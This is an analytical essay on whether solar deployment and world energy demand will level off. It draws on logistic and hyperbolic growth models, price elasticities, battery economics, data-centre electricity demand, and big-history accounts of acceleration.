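Saturation models treat a slowdown like this as the upper half of an S-curve. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes a simple way to fit a logistic curve. If x is capacity and K is the ceiling, the ratio x/(K − x) grows exponentially, so plotting its logarithm against time gives a straight line. An analyst can try different values of K and keep the one that gives the straightest line.

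But early data give a nearly straight line for any large K, because the ceiling affects growth only through the factor (1 − x/K). When capacity is at 10 percent of the ceiling, this factor lowers a growth rate of 25 percent to 22.5 percent, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad year. At half the ceiling, it cuts the growth rate in half, which is much harder to miss.

The two curves below both pass through 0.23 TW in 2015 and 2.9 TW in 2025, which is close to the record. One has a ceiling of 30 TW and an r of 0.263, and the other has a ceiling of 300 TW and an r of 0.254.

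| Year | Ceiling of 30 TW | Ceiling of 300 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2020 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 2025 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 2040 | 25 | 92 |
| 2060 | 30 | 296 |

The two curves differ by at most 3 percent between 2015 and 2025, which is less than the spread in published counts of capacity at the end of 2025 (2.4 to 3.0 TW). By 2060, one curve is ten times as high as the other.

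Estimates from real data are just as unstable. In a logistic model, percentage growth falls in a straight line as capacity rises, and reaches zero at the ceiling. A line through SolarPower Europe's figures for 2022 and 2023 gives no ceiling, because percentage growth was rising. The figures for 2023 and 2024 give a ceiling of about 15 TW, those for 2024 and 2025 about 6 TW, and those for 2025 and the 2026 forecast about 5 TW. SolarPower Europe expects capacity to reach 6.6 TW by 2030, which is above the last two ceilings.

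Additions on a logistic curve peak at the midpoint. If they peaked in 2025, the ceiling would be about twice that year's capacity, or 5.8 TW, enough to supply about a fifth of the world's present electricity. But a peak caused by a policy deadline is weak evidence of where the midpoint is.

Many published S-curves avoid this problem by assuming where growth will level off. *Transmission grid extensions* (2013) fits logistic curves to both each European country's wind and solar record and its targets for later years. *Beyond 2050* (2025) fits a worldwide curve to past capacity and to scenarios such as the IEA's path to net-zero emissions. These curves aren't evidence of a ceiling, though they are useful for planning grids or estimating how many panels will need replacing.

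Aleh Cherp and colleagues relied more on historical data. In 2021 they fitted growth curves to national data and picked out countries where growth had stopped accelerating. In a typical one, solar output had grown by at most 0.6 percent of the country's electricity supply per year. They noted that half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C needed solar output to grow by more than 1.4 percent of world electricity supply per year. In 2025, it grew by about 2 percent.

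Global solar growth can exceed the typical national maximum rate if large countries expand solar power unusually fast or if many countries expand it at once. National S-curves that start at different times can also add up to long-lasting global growth. SolarPower Europe expects installations in 2026 to rise by 48 percent in the Middle East and Africa, and by 18 percent in Asia and the Pacific outside China.

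### Forecasts that levelled off too early

Forecasters have often expected solar growth to level off too early. In 1999, the US Energy Information Administration expected American renewables to grow by less than 1 percent a year until 2020, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Energy Blog*. As wind and solar power took off, forecasters kept expecting growth to flatten almost immediately. Hannam's *Chart of the Day* (2026) describes a new book that plots the International Energy Agency's repeated underestimates. In 2018, mainstream forecasts put solar's share of world electricity in 2050 at about 10 to 25 percent. Solar's share passed 10 percent in the first half of 2026.

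Cost forecasts were also too cautious. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. For their own forecasts, they added random errors to Wright's law, basing the size of the errors on how far such forecasts had missed for more than 50 technologies. They concluded that a fast switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels. Module prices more than halved over the next two years, though partly because Chinese factories had built too much capacity.

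The IEA's newest forecast is again nearly flat, with 3.6 TW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year, about the same as in 2025. The IEA's record is a reason to suspect that this is too low, but it made its earlier forecasts of a plateau while installations were still rising. Recent forecasts have also been too high. In early 2025, BNEF thought that year's installations could reach 700 GW, according to pv magazine, but the total was about 655 GW.

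### Two models of solar power in 2050

Femke Nijsse of the University of Exeter and colleagues (2023) blamed the old errors on outdated data, missing learning curves, and limits that modellers had imposed on deployment and on how far costs could fall. Their own model belongs to a family that began with Mercure (2012), in *FTT:Power*, in which technologies compete for shares of the electricity market. With only two technologies, Mercure's equation becomes

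dS/dt = a S (1 − S)

S is solar power's share. The pace, a, depends on how often solar is the cheaper choice, how fast old power plants retire and how quickly the solar industry can expand. This is a logistic equation, except that a rises as experience makes panels cheaper. With this equation alone, solar would reach 100 percent if it stayed cheaper, so Mercure adds limits on how much solar the grid can handle.

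ASME reports that in Nijsse's results, solar power grows almost exponentially for ten years and then slows, reaching 56 percent of the world's electricity by 2050, while fossil fuels still supply 21 percent. So far, solar has grown almost exponentially, as projected. Its share tripled in the five years to 2025, growing about 25 percent a year.

Solar would have to gain an average of 1.9 percentage points a year to go from 9 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in 2050. It gained about 2 points in 2025, but only a little over 1 point between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. To match Nijsse's result, solar would therefore have to keep up roughly its best pace so far for 25 years, though its growth wouldn't have to stay exponential.

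BNEF's economic model projects that solar's share will only just pass 30 percent by 2050 because cheap coal and gas limit how much solar and storage is worth building, according to pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026). Reaching that share would take growth of less than 1 percentage point a year. BNEF's lead solar analyst, Jenny Chase, expects the actual share to be higher, since solar and batteries have usually beaten forecasts.

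### Why each new panel earns less

The main economic limit on the growth of solar power is that solar farms in a region produce most of their output at the same time. In most power markets, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone. A gas plant may still set the midday price while solar covers only part of demand, but once solar covers all of it, the price can drop to zero. Every solar farm in the region then loses income, including those built years earlier. Prices can even turn negative, because some plants are costly to shut down and some producers earn a subsidy for every unit they sell. Grid operators may also order solar farms to switch off, which is called curtailment.

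pv magazine reports that Spain had 800 hours of zero or negative electricity prices in 2025, about 9 percent of the year. In the first three months of 2026, prices were negative for 397 hours, equal to more than a third of the daylight hours in what is usually one of the weaker seasons for solar power.

Falling costs can't fully make up for this. Suppose solar power costs $40 per megawatt-hour and earns $60 when it supplies 10 percent of a country's electricity. Each additional percentage point lowers what it earns by $1.50, and the cost of solar power falls by 20 percent each time its share doubles. At a share of s percent,

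earnings = 60 − 1.5 × (s − 10)

cost = 40 × (s/10)^(−0.32)

The two meet at a share of about 32 percent, where building more stops being worthwhile. Even if panels were free, building would stop at 50 percent, because beyond that their power would earn nothing. The figures are invented, but they show how solar power can saturate in a market that still buys most of its electricity from other sources.

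### How much batteries help

Battery owners buy power at midday, which raises the midday price, and sell it in the evening, which lowers the evening price. If batteries halved the loss in the example, net of their own cost, the solar share would level off at 60 percent instead of 32. A forecast of where solar power levels off therefore depends largely on how cheap storage is expected to get.

The world added a record 307 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of battery storage in 2025, and BNEF expects 459 GWh in 2026. Chase points out that this year's batteries could store only 43 minutes of peak output from this year's new panels. This comparison understates storage, because panels rarely run at their peak. Their daily output equals roughly 2.4 to 6 hours at full power, so the batteries could store between an eighth and three-tenths of a day's output. Much of the rest is used immediately.

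There is already some evidence that storage works at scale. In California, batteries have begun to stop midday electricity prices from falling. Australian homes added more than 10 GWh of batteries in less than a year, and gas plants there have started to run less during the evening peak.

But batteries become less profitable as more are added to a grid. The first ones can charge cheaply and sell at a high price every evening. Later ones narrow that price gap and sit idle more often, which, as Gombar notes, weakens the case for building them. Batteries that move power from noon to night also do little to meet demand during a dark northern winter.

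### The "solar singularity"

New uses for electricity could also raise the ceiling. Data centres alone won't raise it much. BNEF expects their electricity use to grow by 613 terawatt-hours by 2035, which 250 to 450 GW of panels could supply, less than the world installs in a year. Electric vehicles could raise it more, because a fully electric world fleet would use about 8,300 terawatt-hours a year in 2050, three times what all solar panels produced in 2025.

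Some energy analysts use "solar singularity" to mean a future in which cheap solar power and electrification reinforce each other until solar provides most of the energy supply. The term does not mean that the economy grows ever faster. In one set of scenarios from 2018, solar power produces as much as 100 or even 150 percent of the electricity that forecasters then expected the world to need in 2050. This would require demand to be far higher than forecast, for example because homes, steelworks and cement plants switched from fuel to electricity and heavy industry moved to sunny countries. The scenarios were rough and did not model supply and demand hour by hour.

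BNEF's net-zero scenario is almost as ambitious, with 30.8 TW of panels in 2050, about ten times today's capacity. At the 2025 output per panel, they would produce slightly more electricity than the whole world uses now. Solar deployment would still follow an S-curve in this scenario, but with a much higher ceiling.

### If installations level off

A plateau in yearly installations would come decades before a plateau in solar capacity. If the world installed 600 GW a year from now on and panels lasted 25 years, capacity would grow until the old panels wearing out each year matched the new ones, at

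600 GW × 25 = 15 TW

That would supply about half of the world's present electricity. Percentage growth would fall the whole way, even though the factories never slowed down.

The effect of a plateau on economic output would depend on the price of power at the time. If installations stopped growing while midday power was almost free, the economy would have more energy at noon than it could use, and would instead be short of storage, wires or machines that can run when the sun shines. More panels would then add little to output. If power was still expensive, and permits or trade barriers were keeping people from building, scarce energy could be holding output back.

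Spain's prices look more like the first case, at least around midday. This fits the standard economic models, in which a shortage of other inputs soon limits the gains from more energy. It is weaker evidence against an industrial explosion, because today's buyers of power are households and firms with human workers. An automated economy that could use cheap midday power to build more machines would bid for it, and installations might grow quickly again.

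A new solar boom also would not show that the economy was about to accelerate, because solar generation can grow much faster than the economy. In 2025, it grew about ten times as fast as world economic output.

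## Evidence: does energy use keep rising as energy gets cheaper?

People use more energy when it gets cheaper, but in most studies, energy use rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls. Households in rich countries seem to have roughly enough power for the appliances they own, while demand from data centres keeps growing. Whether world energy use levels off therefore depends heavily on whether people keep finding valuable new uses for energy.

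### What a price cut does to spending

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly use responds to price. At an elasticity of 0.3, a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 0.3 percent. (Economists usually write the number with a minus sign, because use rises when the price falls.) If the elasticity ε is constant and p is the new price as a fraction of the old one, then, as multiples of their old levels,

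use = p^(−ε)

spending = p^(1−ε)

| Elasticity | Use if the price halves | Spending | Use if the price falls tenfold | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 32 | 3.2 |

Suppose energy accounts for 5 percent of the economy and its price halves while total output stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.3, energy's share shrinks to 3.1 percent, and each further price cut matters less, as in the standard growth models. At 1.5, the share grows to 7.1 percent and cheap energy becomes more important. Output can still grow when the share shrinks, since people can spend the savings on other things.

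### Measured elasticities

Carl Shulman, who estimated that solar panels could supply a thousand times present energy use, also collected elasticities for electricity. For households, they range from 0.29 to 0.39 after three years or more. For industry, one study of American states gives a long-run elasticity near 1, and a European study gives 0.75 to 1.01.

Some of the best evidence on households comes from Illinois. *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand* (Deryugina, MacKay and Reif, 2020) studied more than 250 communities there that switched to a cheaper supplier. The old supplier was bound by an expensive long-term contract after shale gas had made power cheap. By the end of the first year, prices had fallen by 24 percent and use had risen by 6.1 percent, compared with similar communities that hadn't switched. The elasticity grew from 0.09 in the first six months to 0.27 two years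 later, and the paper projects that it will reach 0.35 after about ten years, because people need time to buy new appliances. But only about 10 percent of Illinois households heated with electricity, so most had no easy way to use much more of it.

*The Price Elasticity of Electricity Demand in the United States*, by Burke and Abayasekara, compares 48 states, whose average prices in 2015 ranged from 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in Washington to 17.8 cents in Connecticut. States with cheap electricity use far more per person, and the long-run price elasticity for all users together is near 1. Industrial demand responds most to price, partly because factories that use a lot of electricity locate in the cheap states.

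Regional data can overstate how much world energy use would rise if energy got cheaper, because a region with cheap power can attract factories from elsewhere and the whole world can't. Suppose ten regions each use 100 units of power, and one of them halves its price. Its own homes and firms use 30 more units, and smelters that move in from the other regions use another 70. The region's elasticity is 1, but world use has risen by only 30 units. If all ten regions halved their prices, no smelter would have a reason to move, and use would rise by 30 percent everywhere, an elasticity of about 0.38.

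Another reason published studies probably overstate the response is that researchers are more likely to publish large, clear effects. *Price Elasticity of Electricity Revisited* (Sikl, Irsova and colleagues, 2025) combined 4,521 estimates from 413 studies. The average long-run elasticity was 0.53, but correcting for publication bias lowered it to 0.30.

Poorer countries may respond more strongly to energy prices. When the Middle East crisis made gas scarce in 2026, Bangladesh and Pakistan had to cut their electricity use, while use in the largest economies kept growing, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). Uhr (2023) reviewed 76 studies of households in Latin America and the Caribbean and found a long-run price elasticity of 0.46 and an income elasticity of 0.92. Doubling incomes would raise these households' electricity use by about 89 percent, compared with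 38 percent for halving the price.

### A tenfold price cut

Shulman guesses that a tenfold cut in electricity prices would raise use at least severalfold. Industry uses 54 percent of the world's delivered energy. If industry's price elasticity were 0.75 and other users' were 0.3, a tenfold price cut would raise use about fourfold. If industry's elasticity were only 0.5, use would rise 2.6-fold. His guess is plausible but towards the high end of the evidence, all of which comes from much smaller price changes. A tenfold fall in the price of panels would lower customers' bills by much less than tenfold, because customers also pay for wires and storage.

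Falling prices could in principle sustain the growth of solar power by themselves, with more panels making power cheaper and cheaper power creating demand for more panels. Suppose solar supplies all energy, its price follows Wright's law with the exponent b = 0.32 (a 20 percent learning rate), and energy use would grow at a rate g if prices stayed constant. If use grows in proportion to cumulative panel production, then

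growth of energy use = g / (1 − bε)

With g at 2 percent a year, energy use grows by 2.2 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 2.9 percent at an elasticity of 1. The loop sustains itself only if the elasticity ε exceeds 1/0.32, or about 3.1, and all of these estimates are well below that. Solar power can grow much faster than these rates while it replaces coal and gas, because buyers can switch to it without using more energy. After that, its growth would depend mainly on what raises energy demand besides lower prices. Shulman similarly concludes that the learning curve alone wouldn't cut prices fast enough to cover the planet with panels soon.

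### Have rich countries had enough?

American electricity sales grew by 7 percent a year in the 1960s, 4 percent in the 1970s, 3 percent in the 1980s, 2 percent in the 1990s and 1 percent in the 2000s. In 2015 they were slightly lower than in 2007. These figures, which Burke and Abayasekara took from official statistics, look like the top of an S-curve.

High prices don't explain the plateau, since the average price fell by 0.7 percent a year after inflation from 2009 to 2015. The loss of factories explains part of it, because industry bought less power. But sales to homes, shops and offices rose only slightly between 2007 and 2015, while the population grew by about 6 percent, so sales per person fell. Factories moving abroad can't explain that drop. More efficient lamps, refrigerators and air conditioners probably account for much of it, along with the recession.

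Total energy use shows a similar pattern. Americans use roughly a fifth less energy per person than in the late 1970s, although their average income has more than doubled. In the European Union, final energy use fell by 13 percent between 2010 and 2024 while the population grew slightly. High prices played a larger part there, especially after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022. But at an elasticity of 0.3, prices would have had to rise by almost 60 percent and stay there to explain the whole fall. Rising incomes should also have pushed use up, so efficiency gains and the loss of heavy industry must have contributed as well.

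Rich countries also import steel, chemicals and finished goods, and the energy used to make them appears in other countries' statistics. World figures include that energy, and they show no plateau. By the IEA's totals, world energy use per person rose 18 percent, from about 68 gigajoules in 2000 to 80 in 2024.

Even if demand for energy has stopped growing in rich countries, most people live elsewhere and use far less. If everyone used as much final energy as the average European, the world would use about 1.6 times as much as it does now. If everyone used as much primary energy as the average American, it would use about three and a half times as much. Even then, the world would need well under 1 percent of what solar panels could supply.

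Satiation is easiest to see in particular uses of energy. A family won't heat its home to 35 °C just because gas is cheap, and a second refrigerator is less useful than the first. Air conditioning has a similar limit, but many people in hot countries are still buying their first unit. Evans reports that the IEA expects cooling to account for 40 percent of the growth in the world's useful energy consumption over the next decade.

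Electricity use is no longer flat in the United States and the European Union, where the IEA expects it to grow by about 2 percent in 2026. The American growth comes mainly from data centres, air conditioning and industry, and the European growth partly from replacing fuel with electricity. An electric car adds to electricity use but lowers total energy use, so growing electricity demand doesn't show that people want more energy overall. Worldwide, electricity demand will grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand until 2030, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

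### Lighting and the rebound effect

The history of lighting is probably the best-known evidence against early satiation. In 2006, the economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the cost of light in Britain fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while the amount of light each person used rose 6,500-fold. A forecast in 1800 that people would want ten times as much light would have been too low by a factor of several hundred.

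Those figures imply a price elasticity of about 1.1, but incomes also rose 15-fold. If people buy light in proportion to their income, higher incomes account for a factor of 15 in the growth of use, and lower prices account for the remaining factor of about 430. The price elasticity is then about 0.76. Spending on light per person roughly doubled, so its share of income fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. Use can therefore rise enormously while its share of the economy shrinks. Fouquet and Pearson later found that demand for light responded strongly to prices and incomes in the nineteenth century and much more weakly in the twentieth, which looks like late satiation.

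Most of the fall in the cost of light came from better lamps and not from cheaper energy. Greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people use more of it, and this rebound effect cancels part of the energy saving. If a lamp becomes twice as efficient, the energy it takes changes by a factor of

2^(ε−1)

where ε is now the elasticity of demand for light. At 0.3, energy use falls by 38 percent instead of 50. At 1.5, it *rises* by 41 percent. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that British coal use worked this way, with better steam engines leading people to burn more coal in total.

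Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that rebound across the whole economy may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from better efficiency. If so, a 2 percent yearly improvement in efficiency would lower energy use by less than 1 percent a year. A rebound of that size is well short of what Jevons claimed, but it would make efficiency a much weaker explanation for flat energy use than engineering estimates suggest.

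### New uses for cheap power

Elasticities measured at today's prices can leave out uses that make sense only when power is much cheaper, such as making synthetic fuel from water and carbon dioxide. That process turns about half of the electricity into fuel. A barrel of oil contains about 1.7 megawatt-hours of energy, so the electricity for an equivalent barrel of synthetic fuel costs about $68 at $20 per megawatt-hour and $34 at $10, excluding the cost of the plant. Electricity demand might barely respond to falling prices until synthetic fuel became cheaper than oil, then jump.

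Energy use could jump sharply if synthetic fuel replaced oil. The world uses about 200 EJ of oil a year, and making that much synthetic fuel would take about 400 EJ of electricity, nearly four times what the world generates now. But batteries could power most vehicles with far less electricity, so energy use would rise mainly because cheap power had made a wasteful process affordable.

Energy use for desalination has a lower ceiling. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours, and people withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year. Desalinating that much water would take 12,000 terawatt-hours, or around 40 percent of today's global electricity supply. Pumping water inland would add to this, but farms and cities can use only a limited amount of water.

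Automation could also make existing uses of energy more sensitive to price. Shulman points out that petrol use responds weakly to price because driving also takes up the driver's time. If an hour's driving uses $5 of fuel and $20 of the driver's time, free fuel would cut the cost of the trip by only a fifth. A self-driving van has no driver to pay, so cheap power would lower the cost of its trips by a larger share.

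### Does computing have a satiation point?

Data centres are the current test of whether a new use can keep energy demand growing. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7 percent of the world's 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity use. Their use grew by 17 percent that year, compared with 3 percent for all electricity. The IEA projected in November 2026 that they could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026)). World electricity use should reach 33,600 terawatt-hours by then, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would account for 3 percent of that total and about a tenth of the growth since 2025.

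Other forecasts differ widely. 孙 (2026), in *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030*, reports an industry projection of 774 terawatt-hours for China alone. If both forecasts were right, data centers in the rest of the world would use only about 230 terawatt-hours, less than they use now.

Computing shows an extreme version of the rebound effect. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. Besides running more tasks, people moved to ones that use more energy, such as video generation and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have had to rise at least 15-fold to account for the increase in electricity use.

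The growth in AI's electricity demand is weak evidence about how people respond to cheap electricity, because demand keeps growing as better models make new tasks worth doing. Demand from text answers alone would level off quickly. If AI answered every internet search with simple text, it would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use today. At $80 per megawatt-hour, all the power that data centres used in 2025 would have cost about $39 billion, while five technology companies alone made more than $400 billion of capital investments, so free power would have changed their budgets only modestly.

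People can read, watch and listen for only so many hours a day, which limits the computing they can use directly. AI agents that write software or run experiments don't need anyone to watch them, so human attention doesn't limit how much computing they use. One AI chip drawing a kilowatt around the clock for every person on Earth would use about 72,000 terawatt-hours a year, two and a half times the world's current electricity supply, and there is no obvious reason demand would stop at one chip per person. But someone has to pay for the chips, and if additional answers become less valuable, spending will stop growing long before computing reaches any physical limit.

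AI could also raise energy demand by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add only 1 to 4 percent to world energy demand by 2035, because the extra growth would occur mainly in office work and rich countries. That estimate assumes ordinary productivity gains and doesn't cover an economy in which machines build more machines. Factories in such an economy would need power whether or not households wanted more.

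### Power or chips?

The power grid, rather than cheap solar panels or a lack of customers, now seems to set the pace of data-centre growth. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, identifies grids as the bottleneck, rather than AI chips. The article counts 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running constantly at full capacity, they would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as all data centres used in 2025. Some planned sites will never open, so the queue for grid connections overstates demand.

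AI chips are also scarce, and the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, one of their components, to last until at least the end of 2027. Builders also face shortages of electrical equipment and depend on investors who expect large profits. Relieving one of these limits would probably speed up construction only until another constrained it.

The power shortage is mostly a problem of delivering electricity where and when it is needed. A cheap solar farm in the desert doesn't help a data centre that has to wait years for a grid connection and needs electricity all night. Some American developers are therefore building their own gas-fired plants, even though, to keep the supply reliable, they have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Solar panels with enough batteries could do the same job if the batteries became cheap enough.

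## Models that contain both acceleration and a ceiling

Growth can speed up and then level off. The worked examples so far have used either a feedback exponent or a ceiling, but not both. In a model with both, energy use grows faster and faster until it reaches a sizeable fraction of the ceiling, then flattens within a few years.

### Solving the equation with both parts

Let x be energy use as a multiple of today's, so that it starts at 1. Set the ceiling K at 300, roughly what panels covering all the world's land could supply, and r at 3 percent a year. Without extra feedback (e = 0) growth is logistic, and x reaches half the ceiling when

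150 = 300 / (1 + 299 exp(−0.03t))

exp(0.03t) = 299

t = ln(299)/0.03 = 190 years

With a feedback exponent of 0.5, the equation becomes

dx/dt = 0.03 x^1.5 (1 − x/300)

This has no neat formula for x at a given time, but it does have one for the time at which x reaches a given size. Separating the variables and writing u for √x splits the integral into two parts:

0.03t = ∫ 2/u² du + ∫ 2/(300 − u²) du

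Both run from u = 1 to u = √150, or 12.25. The first comes to 2 × (1 − 1/12.25) = 1.837 and the second to 0.095, so

t = (1.837 + 0.095)/0.03 = 64 years

The first part alone describes hyperbolic growth with no ceiling, and would give 61 years. The ceiling adds only three.

| Year | Energy use, e = 0.5 | Growth rate | Energy use, e = 0 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0% | 1 | 3.0% |
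| 32 | 3.7 | 5.7% | 2.6 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 15 | 11% | 4.4 | 3.0% |
| 60 | 64 | 19% | 5.9 | 2.9% |
| 65 | 167 | 17% | 6.9 | 2.9% |
| 70 | 277 | 3.8% | 8.0 | 2.9% |

An observer in year 32, halfway to the 64-year mark, would see that the pace of growth had nearly doubled. The observer couldn't detect the ceiling from the data, because energy use would be at about 1 percent of it. Without feedback, the halfway point is year 95. Energy use is then 16 times its starting level and still growing by 2.8 percent a year, so an observer at that point couldn't detect the ceiling either.

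People get less warning of the ceiling with feedback. Energy use goes from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths in 14 years with feedback, compared with 146 years without it. Percentage growth with feedback peaks at 20 percent a year in year 62, when energy use is a third of the ceiling. In general, it peaks when energy use is a fraction e/(1 + e) of the ceiling.

Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 3,000, would delay the halfway mark by 77 years in the logistic case but by less than two years with feedback. If feedback is strong, therefore, the date when growth ends depends little on exactly how much sunlight panels could catch.

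The exponent of 0.5 is only an assumption. World energy use grew more slowly in 2025 than its average since 1964, so it shows no sign of accelerating yet. Weak feedback would have little effect, since with e = 0.1 and the same ceiling of 300, growth would never exceed 3.8 percent a year.

### How many doublings are left

Counting the doublings left before energy use reaches a ceiling avoids having to choose an exponent. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ceiling divided by present use. Energy use would have to double about 8 times to go from the present 18 terawatts to the 6,000 that Binder's panels would supply from all the world's land, and about 13 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

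| Pace of growth | 18 to 6,000 terawatts (8.4 doublings) | Present use to all sunlight (13.1 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 290 years | 450 years |
| One doubling a year | 8.4 years | 13 years |
| One doubling every 16 days | 134 days | 209 days |

Real growth would take longer than these times because it would slow as it approached the ceiling. The last row also depends on thin-film panels that nobody has built.

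Energy demand rose six-fold over the past 75 years, which is about 2.6 doublings. The 8 doublings that remain on land are only about three times that number. The land limit would also be hard to anticipate, because at one doubling a year, panels would cover only an eighth of the land three years before they covered all of it.

### One large S-curve or many small ones

Some researchers think the long acceleration of history is already ending. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, measures it by "complexity" instead of energy or output. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, returns to his 2002 study of 28 milestones, which run from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumes that all of them were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it added multiplied by the wait until the next one. This gives

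complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

A milestone followed by another after 25 years counts twice as much as one followed by another after 50 years. The running total of these weights fits a logistic curve that was 50.1 percent complete in 1990.

Modis argues that complexity produces more complexity until a system has too many connections to adapt. He compares this to cream mixing into coffee, which forms complicated swirls halfway through and is simple again at the end. But a cup of coffee is close to a closed system, while the Earth takes in sunlight and sheds heat, so the comparison gives little reason to expect complexity on Earth to peak, and even less to expect it to peak now.

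An exponential curve fits the same milestones about equally well, except for the latest point. It predicted five more milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the logistic curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis saw none of the five and took that as evidence for his logistic curve. Their absence is fair evidence against that particular exponential. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, however, had used the same 28 milestones to argue that a singularity was approaching.

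Modis has since added AI as a milestone, dated to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he groups 128 events since the domestication of fire into 14 milestones and expects the next one around 2050–2052. The fit has a high R², 0.985, but the data depart from a plain exponential only from the Renaissance onwards, and AI has no value until the next milestone arrives, so only about five numbers determine the bend of a curve with three adjustable parameters.

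The larger problem is that people choose the milestones by hand. The latest list draws on Carl Sagan's calendar of cosmic history, a Nobel laureate, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT. Someone once told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list. If he had agreed, the gap after the internet milestone of 1995 would have shrunk from 28 years to 9, the internet's complexity would have tripled, and the curve would still be climbing steeply.

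Modis used the Facebook remark to make a different point, that recent events seem more important now than they will later. Forgetting alone could even make change appear to accelerate, because people remember fewer events from the distant past. He thinks the greatest milestones are not affected. Even so, his forecast for 2050 is hard to test, because whoever compiles the next list can count automated research as a new milestone or as part of the AI one.

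In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, David LePoire builds the large curve out of smaller ones. He divides history into three phases (life, humans and civilisation) that began roughly 5 billion, 5 million and 5 thousand years ago. Each phase has about six steps, and each step takes about a third as long as the one before. Civilisation's steps are cities, commerce, science and exploration, industry, and information. At every step, a new way of organising captures or controls more energy.

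For the path as a whole, LePoire combines the hyperbolic and logistic equations:

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

Here y is the fraction of the ceiling reached. The percentage growth rate, ky(1 − y)², rises until y reaches one-third and then falls. The curve resembles the worked example at first but approaches the ceiling much more slowly. Going from 90 to 99 percent of the ceiling takes seven times as long as going from 50 to 90, whereas the two take about the same time on an ordinary logistic curve.

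Some of the evidence comes from energy use per person. In *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, LePoire starts with the 100 watts a person gets from food. He estimates 500 watts per person in late Renaissance Europe, 3,500 in the United States in 1860, and 15,000 there now. The last figure looks too high, since current statistics imply about 9,000, which would make the increase since 1860 less than threefold. He also sorted discoveries in fundamental physics into 12 subfields and found that together they follow a logistic curve with its midpoint around 1925.

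*Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, another paper by LePoire, suggests that energy supply may set the ceiling by determining how close a society gets to a singularity before change slows down. He imagines a world without fossil fuels, where the acceleration of the past two centuries would have ended earlier. By the same reasoning, cheap solar power might allow another step of acceleration. He expects a slowdown rather than a collapse. New technology would keep arriving, but people and institutions would have more time to adjust to it.

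This account has the same weakness as Modis's. An analyst who decides which event marks each step can easily find a steady factor of three between steps. LePoire (2023) acknowledges this in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*, asking whether anyone could disprove a hypothesis built on such ill-defined events.

### Ceilings that innovation can raise

In another family of models, a growing society can raise its own ceiling, and what happens next depends on whether innovation keeps up. The best-known example is based on measurements of cities rather than a chosen list of great events. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, found that total wages in American cities rise with population to the power of 1.12, and patents to the power of 1.27. Doubling a city's population therefore goes with about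 9 percent more wages per person and 21 percent more patents per person. Roads and cables grow more slowly than population.

They turn this into a growth equation:

dN/dt = (Y0/E) N^β − (R/E) N

N is population, Y0 N^β is what the city produces, R is the upkeep per person, and E is what it takes to add one person. If β is below 1, upkeep grows to equal production and the city stops growing. If β is above 1 and production initially exceeds upkeep, growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity, and the feedback exponent is close to β − 1.

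Since no city has infinite resources, the paper argues that growth would end in stagnation and collapse unless a major innovation changed the terms and started a new cycle. The time available before the next singularity is roughly

t = constant / N^(β − 1)

so each innovation has to come sooner than the last. For a city of a million people, the constant gives about 50 years. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Geoffrey West, one of the paper's authors, has said that the world would eventually need the equivalent of an industrial revolution every year.

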